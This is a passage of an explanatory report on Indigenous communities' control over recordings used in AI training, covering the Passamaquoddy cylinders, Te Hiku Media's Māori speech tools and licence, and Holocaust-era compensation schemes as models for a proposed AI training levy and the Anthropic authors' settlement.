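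In April 2018, three years after the restoration began, the Library published the first corrected record, which names the tribe as the creator. Anderson and colleagues note that changing the Library's software was the quickest part, while building a working relationship took years. The software can now record a community's authority over any collection, so the next tribe should not have to wait for that change.

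### Do the labels bind anyone?

The corrected records carry three Traditional Knowledge Labels, short statements of how a community wants others to treat its material. Anderson and Kim Christen, a specialist in digital archives, began Local Contexts, the project behind the labels, in 2010. They first planned licences modelled on Creative Commons, but only a copyright owner can license a work. In most Indigenous collections, the owner was the researcher, missionary or official who had made the recording, or the copyright had expired. A community can use a label without owning the copyright. There are now 30 labels, covering where material comes from, how to handle it and which uses the community permits, and each community adapts the wording.

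One of the Passamaquoddy labels, *Ma yut monuwasiw* ("This is not sold"), begins, "This material should not be used in any commercial ways". Of the other two, one calls for correct attribution and the other permits educational use.

None of the three labels is binding. Anderson describes them as an educational intervention, not a legal one, and acknowledges that they cannot restrict material. On the Library of Congress page for one recording, *Passamaquoddy story of the Fisher and the Sable, part 4*, the tribe "requests" compliance, and users have to make their own legal assessment. By contrast, the 2024 rules under the 1990 US law on Native American remains require museums to get a tribe's consent before letting anyone study the remains.

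A label can still affect what people do. A teacher or documentary maker who looks up a song will see the tribe's wishes beside it, and most will probably respect them. The Library also respects them, offering the recordings only for non-commercial purposes such as education and research. Labels have much less effect on someone who copies a million files without looking at them.

### Who owns the copyright

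If the tribe owned the copyright, it would not need to rely on requests, but experts disagree even about whether a copyright still exists. Anderson wrote in the earlier article that US law protects the recordings until 2067. The 2026 guide, with Anderson as first author, states that the copyright has expired.

US law probably protects the sound recordings on the cylinders until 15 February 2067. The songs and stories themselves are traditional, and Harbeson (2023), in *Restitution of Tribal Voices*, considers material of this kind likely to be in the public domain, meaning that anyone may use it. But US law protects recorded sound separately. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Classics Protection and Access Act*, a 2018 statute ended protection on 31 December 2021 for recordings first published before 1923. Recordings made before 15 February 1972 that fit none of the statute's dated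 categories are protected until 15 February 2067. The cylinders' status therefore depends on whether anyone published them before 1923. Fewkes described them in a folklore journal in 1890, but keeping the cylinders in a Harvard museum does not seem to count as publishing them.

The owner is harder to identify. Anderson says the rights went to Fewkes because he made the recordings, and that the tribe has none. Harbeson is less certain, because performers can also count as authors of a recording and Congress has never said how to decide between them and the person running the machine. The heirs of Selmore and Josephs might therefore have a claim. Harbeson also argues that the 2018 statute, possibly by accident, lets tribes sue over recordings made on their lands and brings some tribal law into copyright. That argument probably does not help the Passamaquoddy, because it covers only land that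 was part of a reservation under federal law at the time, and Calais lies outside both of the tribe's reservations.

The Library asked both the tribe and the Peabody Museum to agree before it put the recordings online, which suggests it thought the museum might still have rights in them. In *Passamaquoddy Traditional Knowledge Labels*, the tribe says it is the authority over the recordings "regardless of who is considered the 'legal owners'". That is a defensible moral claim, similar to the Boston museum's view that David Drake was the first owner of his jars. But in court, a company that trained a commercial model on the cylinders would more likely be liable to Harvard than to the tribe.

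The 2018 statute also has an exception that could work against tribes. Anyone may use an old recording non-commercially if nobody is exploiting it commercially, provided they first make a reasonable search, file a notice and give the rights owner 90 days to object. A tribe that does not count as the rights owner may have no power to object. AIPI also points out that collectors often left out the performers' names and the place of recording, so a good-faith search may never lead to the tribe.

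### When a copy takes something away

The Library gave up very little, since it still has the cylinders and the digital files, and its catalogue is better than before. Returning copies is also cheap. In the 1980s a $118,000 grant covered part of the cost of taking tapes to about 100 tribal communities. That is about $1,200 per community, less than a tenth of the average recent federal grant for returning Native American remains and objects.

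Critics distrust digital return for the same reason. In a 2013 essay, the museum scholar Robin Boast and Jim Enote, a Zuni museum director, objected to the phrase "virtual repatriation". They argued that repatriation means handing over ownership, and that a museum that sends copies has only shared information. This objection is strong when the claimant wants an object. A scan of a Benin plaque cannot go back on a palace altar, and a museum that offers one instead of the plaque has refused the claim. The objection is weaker for the cylinders, because the Passamaquoddy lacked the recorded sound, and the wax is worn and fragile.

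The singers Fewkes recorded in 1890 still knew their songs afterward, just as an illustrator still has the drawings a developer copies. This is the main reason museum cases are a poor guide to AI training. A museum that returns a bronze loses it, so the return shows that the museum accepts the claim. A developer can send an author a copy of her own book without losing anything, and the author gains nothing from receiving it.

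Copying a funeral song that only mourners should hear takes something from them, because the song is no longer secret once outsiders have it. This is worse than losing an object, because an object can be returned but nobody can make the song secret again. The claim that copying harms nobody holds for works whose makers want an audience and object only to the terms, but not for sacred or private material, where money is also least likely to help.

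Letting the claimant refuse to share copied material is a better sign that the holder accepts the claim. The Library of Congress did this when it sent the Passamaquoddy the files first and let them decide what to share.

### The dispute over open access

In *Response to the 2018 Sarr-Savoy Report*, Pavis and Wallace (2019) worried that a state could give back objects but keep control of the copies, the reverse of digital return. In the 2018 report, the economist Felwine Sarr and the art historian Bénédicte Savoy had advised President Emmanuel Macron to return African objects that France took in the colonial period. They also briefly recommended systematically digitising France's documents about Africa and putting them on a single open-access website, with free use as the final goal.

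The legal scholars Pavis and Wallace took this as applying to everything France returned, and they objected on three grounds. French institutions would presumably scan the objects before returning them, and French and EU law might then give those institutions new rights in the scans, though lawyers have not settled the question. France would also be asking African countries to accept an openness that its own museums avoid. Pavis and Wallace could list only 13 French institutions that made some or all of their collections freely reusable. Their main objection was that choosing what to digitise and publish is part of looking after heritage, so the choice belongs to the owner, and requiring the recipient to publish makes the return conditional. They did not oppose open access as such, and accepted that communities might well choose it.

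In *Response to the Sarr-Savoy Report*, a reply on a mailing list for supporters of open access to museum collections, Leva (2019) argued that if the problem is a double standard, France could require openness of all its institutions. It could also waive any rights of its own in the scans and leave the original authors' copyright alone. Leva did not see how reducing access further would help anybody.

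Leva's rule answers the first two objections, because if France opened everything and claimed nothing, there would be no French monopoly and no special rule for Africa. It does not answer the third. The rule would make a recording of a funeral as free to use as a scan of a Monet, but less access would help the mourners' descendants. Leva's concern about closure still matters, because control by a community means control by particular people in it. The Benin dispute showed how hard it can be to identify those people, and an official who receives an archive could shut out citizens as easily as foreigners.

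The open-access movement has since moved closer to Pavis and Wallace's position. Creative Commons published the 2026 guide jointly with Local Contexts, and both organisations accept that there are legitimate reasons not to share some heritage openly, even when copyright has expired. Open access also carries more risk than it did in 2019. People worried then about souvenir makers and careless websites, but a free archive of African or Māori recordings is now good material for training speech and music models.

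### The CARE principles

The guide relies on the four CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and advocates, released in 2019. *Collective benefit* means that the community as a whole should gain from the use of its data. *Authority to control* means that Indigenous peoples decide how others collect, hold and use the data. *Responsibility* means that those who work with the data must show how their work supports the community. *Ethics* means that people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including in unplanned later uses.

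CARE complements FAIR, an older set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data that is easy for other scientists to find and reuse also suits web crawlers. CARE covers whether others should use the data and who decides. A scientist can follow both by publishing a description of a recording with the community's contact details, while the community keeps the sound file.

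Like the labels, the CARE principles are voluntary. Scientific repositories and publishers have begun to apply them and can refuse datasets that don't meet them, but nobody can impose them on an AI developer that collects material directly from the web. The principles also refer to "Indigenous peoples" in general, while decisions require a particular body with staff and a budget. Te Hiku Media is one of the few to have built such a body around language data.

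### Te Hiku Media's own speech recognition

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station and belongs to five iwi, or tribes, of New Zealand's Far North. It has thousands of hours of archive recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted to transcribe them with speech recognition software rather than by hand. Such software is trained on labelled speech, which is recordings paired with their exact words. Te Hiku recorded elders first, because it wanted to transcribe speech like theirs, but it needed far more material.

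In 2018 Te Hiku Media held a competition in which people read phrases aloud into an app. More than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, which produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Te Hiku then built a transcription tool, and later a synthetic Māori voice, with a local firm, Dragonfly Data Science. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes the next step, Papa Reo, a platform meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build similar tools.

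The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2022 that Te Hiku's first model was 86 per cent accurate. In 2024 NVIDIA, whose software and chips Te Hiku uses, gave 92 per cent for te reo and 82 per cent for speech that mixes it with English. Developers usually measure this through the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where N is the number of words in the correct transcript, S the number the system got wrong, D the number it missed and I the number it added. If NVIDIA's figures are one minus this rate, an editor would have to fix about 80 errors in a 1,000-word transcript of te reo and 180 in a bilingual one. That is good enough for searching an archive or making a first draft. It leaves a lot of checking for a linguist.

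### The Kaitiakitanga Licence

Te Hiku releases its data and tools under the Kaitiakitanga Licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and a guardian cares for something on behalf of others and cannot simply sell it. The first term of the Papa Reo version is that guardianship remains with Te Hiku. Users may not use the service for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own collections of Māori language data. Any use of the recordings must benefit Māori people. According to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, the licence also covers partnerships with outside organisations. When Te Hiku worked with New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, the terms RNZ published ruled out rebroadcasting or reusing the recordings beyond what the parties had agreed.

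Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* also explains why Te Hiku rejected an ordinary open-source licence. Te Hiku argues that colonisation left Māori with fewer means to use public goods, so data that are free to everybody mostly help those who already have engineers and computers. Opening everything would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally". This argument about who gains from openness seems right about the present. A small iwi radio station and OpenAI could download the same 300 hours of speech, but only OpenAI could train a world-leading model on it within weeks.

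The licence gives Te Hiku more power than the Passamaquoddy have, for two reasons. Te Hiku organised and holds the recordings, so it can set conditions that bind anyone who accepts them by contract. It also rarely needs to hand over any data, because outside developers use Papa Reo through an interface, sending in audio and getting text back, while the recordings and the model stay with Te Hiku. Keeping the data probably matters more, because it works even against people who would ignore a contract.

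Te Hiku is not publicly known to have sued anyone for breaking its licence, so the licence's weak points are untested. A judge might find "benefit to Māori" too vague to enforce. In practice Te Hiku decides what counts as a benefit, even though it belongs to only five of New Zealand's many iwi. The licence would bar a Māori start-up elsewhere from using Papa Reo to build a rival language collection, just as it would bar a foreign company. Contributors did know whom they were giving their voices to, unlike most people whose data is in a training dataset.

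Other Māori groups are now building AI. Eley (2026), in *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’*, describes the university's Māori voice project as part of a Māori-led effort. Tukaki (2026), in *Māori-Led AI*, reported in August on a new partnership intended to build on *tikanga*, Māori custom. Having more than one guardian would reduce the dependence on Te Hiku, but would also raise the question of whose permission an outsider needs. Funding is also uncertain, because the New Zealand government's seven-year grant for Papa Reo began in 2020 and runs out in about 2027.

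### Whisper's 1,381 hours

On 21 September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. This is 0.2 per cent of Whisper's training data, but more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its campaign.

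Te Hiku's staff objected within months in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), though they also called a single model for many languages ground-breaking. Chandran reports similarly mixed views among other Indigenous specialists, who thought that such tools could help revive languages but that taking the data without consent risked abuse and the distortion of their culture.

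There is a case for Whisper. Anyone can download it for free, including a Māori school that would rather not ask Te Hiku, and most of the audio was presumably on the open web because somebody wanted it heard. A language with few speakers may also gain from being included in a tool that millions use. But OpenAI has not published a list of the recordings it used to train Whisper, so speakers and broadcasters cannot check whether theirs are among them.

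It is also unclear how good Whisper's Māori training data were. OpenAI reported in its Whisper paper that most of the audio labelled as Welsh for translation was English, because a program had misidentified the language. Some of the 1,381 hours labelled as Māori may have the same fault, which a fluent speaker would notice quickly. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, that leadership from the language community keeps out inaccurate data and reduces bias and surveillance. The 92 per cent figure does not show that Te Hiku's model beats Whisper, because the two organisations tested on different recordings.

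Similar complaints have reached music. Husband (2026) reported in June, in *Dame Hinewehi Mohi*, on revelations that AI companies had used well-known Australian and New Zealand songs without permission. The record companies and songwriters in that dispute own copyrights and can sue, but te reo, the language of some of the songs, has no owner in copyright law, even though New Zealand law recognises it as a *taonga*, a treasure, of the Māori people. At a summit in November, the Māori technologist Amber Craig urged people to stop giving data to companies that "don't care about us", according to Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*.

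### After a file has been scraped

A Traditional Knowledge Label is stored in the catalogue record, not the audio file. If a crawler downloads only the audio, the label is lost, and the next person to receive the file won't know it existed. The Library of Congress stores the labels in a form that programs can read, so developers can easily respect them, but they lose nothing by ignoring them.

A licence has a similar gap because it binds only those who accept it. If a Te Hiku partner leaked recordings and a third company trained on them, Te Hiku could sue the partner for breach of contract. Against the third company it would need a copyright claim, which might fail if the law treats training as a permitted use. Even if the claim succeeded, unlearning could not reliably remove the voices from a finished model. A claim over Whisper could not withdraw the model from use either, because OpenAI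 published the weights and cannot recall the copies.

The strongest protection is therefore for a community to decide what to share before publication, as the Passamaquoddy now can with sacred recordings and as Te Hiku does by holding its speech data itself. This means some members of the public will not hear some recordings. It also costs money, and a community whose recordings are in a distant archive first needs the archive's cooperation.

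Archives could strengthen these communities' legal position at little expense by transferring copyright to them, which Anderson and colleagues recommend wherever possible. If Harvard still has rights in the Fewkes cylinders, it could assign them to the tribe now, without moving any object. The tribe could then turn its requests into licence terms and sue for infringement in its own name until 2067. In the European Union it could also opt out of text and data mining, which it probably cannot do with a label alone. Berlin did something comparable when it gave Nigeria title to bronzes that stayed in the museum. However, the transfer would not cover new recordings of the songs by other singers, and it would not protect a language.

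Lawmakers could go further and make labels binding on AI developers, for example by denying the fair-use defence to a company that ignored one. But anybody could then restrict the use of public-domain material by attaching a label to it. A register of communities entitled to label recordings of their own members would reduce that risk, though officials would have to decide who counts as a community. They could exclude some, as the US federal government does with the tribes it does not recognise.

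For people who don't hold copyright, the best legal argument has been that someone broke a promise to them. In the 1990s members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to Arizona State University for research on diabetes. They later learned that scientists had also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The tribe sued in 2004, and in 2010 the university returned the remaining samples and paid $700,000 to 41 members. The FTC's case against Everalbum also rested on what the company had told its users. Both the university and Everalbum had dealt directly with the people whose material they used and had told them how they would use it. A developer that scrapes the web makes no such promise, so it can be in a safer legal position than a researcher who asked for consent and then went beyond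 it.

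## Compensation commissions and the proposal for a training levy

Jewish families can never get back much of what the Nazis and their collaborators took from them. Looters shipped furniture to Germany, officials sold off businesses, and many paintings have vanished. Several European governments have set up public bodies to pay for such losses. Authors whose books were used to train an AI model have a similar problem, because nobody can reliably remove a book from a trained model. An Indian government committee and several European legal scholars have therefore proposed a training levy, a standing charge on AI developers that would pay creators without requiring proof that a developer used a particular work.

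### Claiming from the French commission

France set up its commission, known by its French initials CIVS, in September 1999. It advises the prime minister on claims for property that Jews in France lost through persecution between 1940 and 1944. CIVS (2024) lists the losses the commission will pay for, including the contents of looted flats, the tools of seized businesses, unpaid insurance policies, bank accounts, valuables that guards confiscated in internment camps, and the fees families paid smugglers to get them out of the occupied zone. The commission does not pay for lost earnings, or for suffering, which it regards as beyond repair.

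Victims and their heirs can apply to the French commission, with no closing date for most claims and no limit on how distant an heir may be. Since 2012 it has also accepted people who inherited everything under the will of a victim's descendant. Belgium's commission, which ran from 2001 to 2007, paid only relatives up to the third degree. Associations cannot claim compensation in France, which would be a serious gap in any scheme for AI, where a community or a choir may have the claim.

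The commission presumes that claimants are honest. According to *La réparation par la France des spoliations de biens culturels* (2024), a study by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, a claimant can open a file with little more than the victims' names, the family relationship and a list of what the victims lost. Few families have written evidence, and most rely on stories that parents or grandparents told them. The commission's staff then search archives in Paris and Berlin. A judge assigned to the case reports on what they find, the family can speak at a hearing, and a panel decides on grounds of fairness where the records are incomplete.

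Claimants do not need a lawyer, and the commission that judges their claim also looks for evidence. By contrast, authors who suspect a developer of using their books have to look for evidence themselves.

### What a lost painting is worth

The commission pays the market value of a lost artwork on the date of the loss. If nobody recorded a price, it uses the average for comparable works, where necessary from sales between 1939 and 1956. If a collector lost two paintings in 1942 that were then worth the same, the heirs would receive the same sum for each, even if one artist is now forgotten and the other's work sells for millions. Some heirs have objected to this rule, and an adjustment for inflation would not satisfy them, since prices for famous artists' work have risen much faster than prices in general. French administrative courts have not overturned the rule.

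The rule is defensible when a painting has disappeared, because the state has not gained from its rise in value. It would be much harder to defend for AI training. A developer that copied a novel in 2020 could argue that a licence would have cost very little, since hardly anyone knew then what language models would earn. But the developer still has the model and keeps the later gain.

A West German law of 1957 compensated many of the same families, usually for about half of the estimated loss, and the commission pays the rest. It has paid €95.6 million in 5,634 such files. It also asks heirs to promise to repay the compensation if they later recover the work.

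### Who pays, and from what

The French state pays for most losses. Banks pay for the accounts they blocked, under a 2001 agreement between France and the United States that ended class actions against the banks in American courts. The banks financed two funds, which CIVS's *Rapport semestriel relatif à l’Accord de Washington* (2026) describes in detail.

Fund B held a fixed $22.5 million and could pay claimants who had very little proof. Someone with only a sworn statement about a relative's account could receive a flat sum, which would be $3,000 in the one such case still pending in May 2026. This route closed to new claimants in February 2005, and the commission has rejected 835 files for missing that deadline. Fund A has no deadline and pays for accounts that documents confirm. When Fund B ran out in October 2008, Fund A took over its payments, as the agreement required. The banks must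 keep at least $5 million in Fund A while the commission is still working.

An AI scheme could copy the two levels of proof, with a small flat payment for a plausible claim and a larger one for a documented claim. The French banks accepted the weaker standard for small sums and for a limited time, which seems a reasonable concession to end the lawsuits.

### Totals and delays

By 31 May 2026 the commission had opened 30,221 files and made 35,967 recommendations. According to the Cour des comptes, prime ministers have departed from its advice only twice. By the end of 2024 it had recommended that the state pay €551 million and the banks about €46 million. A budget report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, gives a lower figure for the state, €524.5 million by mid-2025. Most of the difference is probably the €24.2 million that the commission has set aside for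 heirs it has not found.

The average recommendation was €16,600 up to 2017 and €55,100 between 2018 and 2023. The rise partly reflects more claims for art. The commission now receives far fewer claims than in its early years. In 2024 it received 77 claims and recommended that the state pay €1.67 million. It had set aside €13.6 million that year for two files that included art, so at least one was evidently still pending.

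Between 2020 and 2023, files that included cultural property took 1,307 days on average, more than three and a half years. The culture ministry's researchers, who investigate these files, had 54 of them open in May 2024. The commission had decided only 44 in the four years to April 2023, and at that pace the open files alone would take almost five years. Frédérique Dreifuss-Netter, who chairs the commission, acknowledges that the time taken is "sometimes excessive".

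### Austria's fixed sum

The French state has no cap on its total payments, but Austria set one. Under a 2001 agreement with the United States, Austria put $210 million into a General Settlement Fund for people whom the Nazis had persecuted in Austria, and for their heirs. The fund received 20,702 applications before its deadline, and its claims committee recognised losses of about $1.5 billion. That was roughly seven times the money available, so successful applicants received only part of their recognised losses.

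A single rate would have been

rate = money available / total recognised losses = 210 / 1,500 = 14 per cent.

The fund had three rates because it divided the money between separate procedures. One was for insurance policies. A "claims-based" procedure covered losses that applicants could document, and an "equity-based" one mainly covered losses that did not meet the claims-based requirements. General Settlement Fund's *Payments* gives the rates, which would have had the following effect on a recognised loss of $100,000.

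| Procedure | Rate | Early payment | Closing payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims-based | 10.565% | $10,000 | $565 | $10,565 |
| Equity-based | 17.165% | $15,000 | $2,165 | $17,165 |
| Insurance | 20.736% | $15,000 | $5,736 | $20,736 |

A family that could document the loss of a $100,000 business therefore received less than one with the same recognised loss but weaker evidence. This unintended result came from dividing the money before anyone knew how many claims each procedure would attract. At Austria's average rate, the French state would have paid about €77 million instead of €551 million.

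A cap lets the payer know its cost from the start and close the matter. Claimants carry the risk, since every successful application reduces the payments to others, and they also have to wait longer. The Austrian fund originally planned to pay nobody until it had decided every application, because only then could it calculate the rates. Parliament changed the law in 2005 to allow advances, and in 2009 to allow final payments before the fund had decided the last cases. The government added about $4.5 million so that claimants with late decisions would receive the same rates, which meant the cap was not entirely fixed.

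The committee finished its decisions in 2012. The fund had paid $214.9 million by May 2019, when it stopped making new payments, according to the General Settlement Fund's *Approx. 215 million US dollars paid out to around 25,000 beneficiaries* (2019). That is an average of about $11,800 for each of the 18,155 successful applications.

### A painting the Tate kept

Payment can also settle a claim to an object that everyone can see. In the 1930s a Jewish banker in Düsseldorf owned *A View of Hampton Court Palace* by Jan Griffier the Elder. The Nazis shot him in 1937, and his widow fled to Brussels, where she parted with the painting for less than it was worth. It ended up in the Tate Gallery in London. According to J., a Jewish newspaper in California, one of the banker's sons approached the gallery in July 1999 and asked for money.

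Britain had no procedure for such claims until the government set up the Spoliation Advisory Panel in February 2000. The panel's first case was the Griffier. *Fair play, not the letter of the law for Tate restitution case* (Lee, 2001) reported its finding that the Tate had legal title but that the family deserved payment on ethical grounds. The panel considered the circumstances of the sale tantamount to force. It recommended an *ex gratia* payment of £125,000, a moral gesture without legal liability, and asked the Tate to display the painting's history beside it. The government accepted the report on the day it came out, 18 January 2001 (Hansard, 2001).

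The claim took 18 months from the first approach. The Art Newspaper's *Tate acknowledges View of Hampton Court Palace as Nazi war loot* (1999) had valued the painting at £120,000 to £200,000, and the payment was near the bottom of that range. An adviser to the claimant's side said it roughly matched the painting's value after restoration and insurance costs, and called it "a pretty good deal". The panel had based the payment on something close to the current price, which is much better for a family than the French rule when the work has survived and gained value. Taxpayers funded the payment, though, and the Tate kept the painting.

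### Does payment buy off the claim?

Critics say compensation reduces a moral wrong to a debt, because the holder can pay, keep the property and never have to discuss the matter again. The Austrian fund gives this criticism some support, because claimants had to sign a waiver before receiving a tenth or a fifth of what they had lost. Raoul Meyer had a similar objection as an owner asked to pay, and he refused to buy back his own Pissarro.

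The French commission can fairly reply that it recommends money only when return is impossible, and that the repayment rule keeps the family's claim to the object alive. Its vice-chair, Christophe Devys, says that claimants mostly want somebody to recognise their parents or grandparents as victims, and that the sums are usually modest. One claimant, Grégory Méra-Goldberg, described the hearing in 2024 as the start of mourning for relatives whom the family had never discussed. Officials have an interest in presenting their work this way, but other families have shown by giving away recovered property that money was not their aim. When France returned two paintings to the 48 heirs of Mathilde Javal in June 2024, the heirs gave both to the Louvre.

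Such a small payment makes the waiver harder to defend. Giving up an uncertain lawsuit for a definite sum can be a reasonable bargain, but the Austrian applicants did not negotiate this one, and many were too old to wait for better terms.

### Heirs who die waiting

Delay does more harm here than in most legal disputes because the people with the closest connection to the loss are very old. The General Settlement Fund's *Statistical Report on the Proceedings before the Claims Committee* (2019) counts 4,233 applicants, about one in five, who had died and whose heirs the fund had traced. The fund helped elderly applicants by giving them priority for advance payments, but those payments began only at the end of 2005.

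In France, the heirs of the sculptor Chana Orloff received a first recommendation in 2007. When the commission returned to the case in February 2026, one of her grandchildren or great-grandchildren had died during the proceedings, and a widow and six children had taken that heir's place (CIVS's *Avis n°4753* (2026)). Deaths during long proceedings increase the number of people the commission has to find and satisfy, which delays the case further.

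A slow process is hard on people who want an answer while they are alive, even though the research is worth having and a claim survives the claimant. A commission could meet much of the need by paying an advance as soon as it accepts that a loss occurred, as Austria eventually did.

Serge Klarsfeld, who leads an association of the children of Jews deported from France, made the opposite complaint in 2009. He wanted the commission to stop accepting claims at the end of 2011, because most new claimants had never known the victims. The Cour des comptes checked 44 files containing cultural property that the commission examined between 2019 and 2023. In 33 of them, the closest claimant was the victim or belonged to one of the next two generations, so Klarsfeld's point was weaker than one might expect, though the connection is weakening quickly. Half of the 44 files also involved a representative,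 in some cases a firm that looks for heirs and offers to act for them. Such firms are generally thought to keep 30 to 40 per cent of the proceeds.

### Why a levy would not examine claims

A commission that examines individual losses could not handle the claims arising from AI training. In its first two decades, the French commission made about 1,750 recommendations a year. At that rate, even one claim each from a million illustrators would take more than 570 years. Most illustrators would also be unable to prove that a developer had used their work.

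European countries have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s. West Germany introduced a levy on recording equipment in 1965 because people were taping music at home and nobody could monitor them. Buyers of tape recorders paid the levy even if they never copied a protected song. Collecting societies, which license works and gather royalties for large numbers of rights holders, divided the money according to estimates of what people were likely to copy. A training levy would likewise charge all developers and pay creators on some general measure, without tracing individual works into models.

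Such a levy would pay for a practice that continues and would make it lawful, whereas the French and Austrian payments compensate people for a wrong that has ended. A family that refuses money for a stolen painting can go on asking for the painting, but an author who refused the levy would get nothing, and training on the author's books would continue.

### India's compulsory licence

India has the most detailed official plan. In December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which is responsible for copyright, published a *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* by a committee it had appointed that April. The committee proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access. Copyright owners would have a right to payment but no right to refuse. The licence would not entitle developers to bypass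 paywalls or use pirate libraries.

Developers would pay a flat percentage of the worldwide revenue they earn from AI systems they trained on protected works. The committee left the rate to a government-appointed body, whose decisions courts could review. Developers would start paying when a system begins to earn money, and would also pay for systems already on the market. One non-profit organisation, made up of bodies representing rights holders, would collect the royalties and divide them among classes of work, such as books or music. The member bodies would then pass them on to creators who had registered their works. Money for people who did not belong to any member body would be held for a limited period in case they came forward, much as the French commission reserves shares for missing heirs.

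The committee had practical reasons for denying a veto. An opt-out helps large publishers with technical staff far more than a poet who posts work on other people's websites, and it cannot remove copies already circulating. Individual licences would favour rich developers, because a start-up could not negotiate with thousands of publishers. A compulsory licence gives the start-up the same access as Google and charges it nothing until it has revenue.

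These are good arguments for payment without proof, but weaker ones against any right to refuse. The committee could have combined a default licence with an opt-out and accepted that the opt-out would work imperfectly. A compulsory licence would also override objections that have nothing to do with money. If a community had put a recording of a ceremony on its own website, a developer could presumably train on it and send the community a royalty. The Passamaquoddy and Te Hiku Media have spent years trying to prevent that kind of use.

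Nasscom, the technology industry's association, sat on the committee and dissented. It wanted an exception that would let developers mine text and data without paying, with an opt-out for rights holders. The department extended its consultation into February 2026. When the consultation closed, the plan was still a committee recommendation that set no rate, and it cannot take effect unless Parliament amends the Copyright Act of 1957.

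Worldwide revenue is a questionable base for the levy. If India charged 2 per cent of it and 30 other countries did the same, developers would owe 62 per cent of their revenue. Charging only the revenue earned within each country would avoid this overlap, but India would receive much less. A levy on any kind of revenue would also miss developers that give their models away, and would lead to disputes over companies that build a model into a search engine or a phone and earn their money from something other than the model.

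### European proposals

Spain proposed a milder version in November 2024, when its culture ministry published a draft decree on extended collective licences for AI training. Under such a licence, a collecting society can license works by non-members unless they object. Many creators opposed the decree because they had not asked any society to license their work for AI and expected little money from it. The ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

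Legal scholars have mostly argued for a remuneration right attached to an exception, under which the law would permit training without consent and authors would receive a claim to payment in return. Jenkins (2025), in *A Principle of Artistic Data Sovereignty*, bases such a right on authors' interest in controlling what others do with their creative expression. She calls works that a developer has converted for training "artistic data". She thinks a model's value comes from the accumulated work of many people, so she prefers to assess contributions by creative community rather than through individual claims. She also wants artists to remain free to use generative AI in their own work, which is one reason she chooses payment over a veto.

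Her argument is stronger for paying authors than for paying publishers, whose rights rest on investment. India's plan pays copyright owners, so a novelist who had signed away all rights might receive nothing. A European right could avoid this if legislators made the author's share impossible to sign away, as it is under some existing remuneration rights.

In 2023 Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, proposed a levy on what the systems produce instead of on their training. Providers would pay because their output replaces human work, and the money would go to collecting societies' social and cultural funds. The levy would apply even to a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures. It answers Goetze's complaint about unfair competition better than a training levy does, but it does less for the complaint about consent, because developers would be paying for their effect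 on the market and not for the use of anyone's work.

### How small each share would be

The usual objection to all these schemes is that each creator would receive very little. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* argues that nobody can trace an output to the works behind it, so a levy would have to pay by contribution to the training data, and there is so much data that each payment would be tiny. The article predicts that most of the money would go to collecting societies or corporate intermediaries, with no significant benefit to creators, but it gives no figures.

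A rough calculation is possible. Assume that the developers covered by a levy earn $100 billion a year, that the rate is 2 per cent, and that collection and distribution use up 15 per cent of the proceeds. None of these figures comes from a proposal. If R is revenue, r the rate, c the share lost to administration and N the number of people who divide the rest equally, each receives

R × r × (1 − c) / N.

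The amount to distribute is $1.7 billion a year.

| Who shares the money | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| 50 million people who have posted work online, equally | $34 each |
| 5 million registered creators, equally | $340 each |
| 500,000 full-time professionals, equally | $3,400 each |
| Owners of 5 billion works, paid by the work | $0.34 a work, or $13.60 for an illustrator with 40 drawings |

Techdirt is right about the schemes that try to include everyone or pay by the work. Raising the rate would not make them work, since giving five million creators $5,000 each would take more than 29 per cent of revenue. But a narrower group would receive sums that matter to people on low incomes, so the result depends heavily on who qualifies. Administrative costs would also matter more if the payments were small, since sending $13.60 to an illustrator abroad could easily cost more than $2.

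The levy has the same weakness as Austria's fund. The amount available depends on revenue rather than the value of the works, and every new claimant reduces the others' shares. Austria could pay about $11,800 per successful application because there were only 18,155. The authors' settlement with Anthropic also divides a fixed sum, among a closed list of books. A training levy would have no limit on the number of claimants unless legislators set one.

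They could also stop dividing the money equally. The same $1.7 billion would pay for 85,000 grants of $20,000 a year, awarded by the kind of cultural fund that Senftleben has in mind. Working artists would notice grants of that size, but most of the people whose work trained the models would receive nothing, so the grants would be arts funding rather than restitution.

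## The Anthropic authors' settlement: payment and deletion of pirated copies

A US class action has begun to pay authors, which no training levy has done yet. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, the largest recovery in any copyright case, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the files. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the first payments were due in the week of 23 November. A novelist with an ordinary publishing contract should end up with about $1,560 for each listed book. Many other authors whose books Anthropic downloaded will get nothing, often because nobody registered the copyright in time.

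### How one judge separated training from piracy

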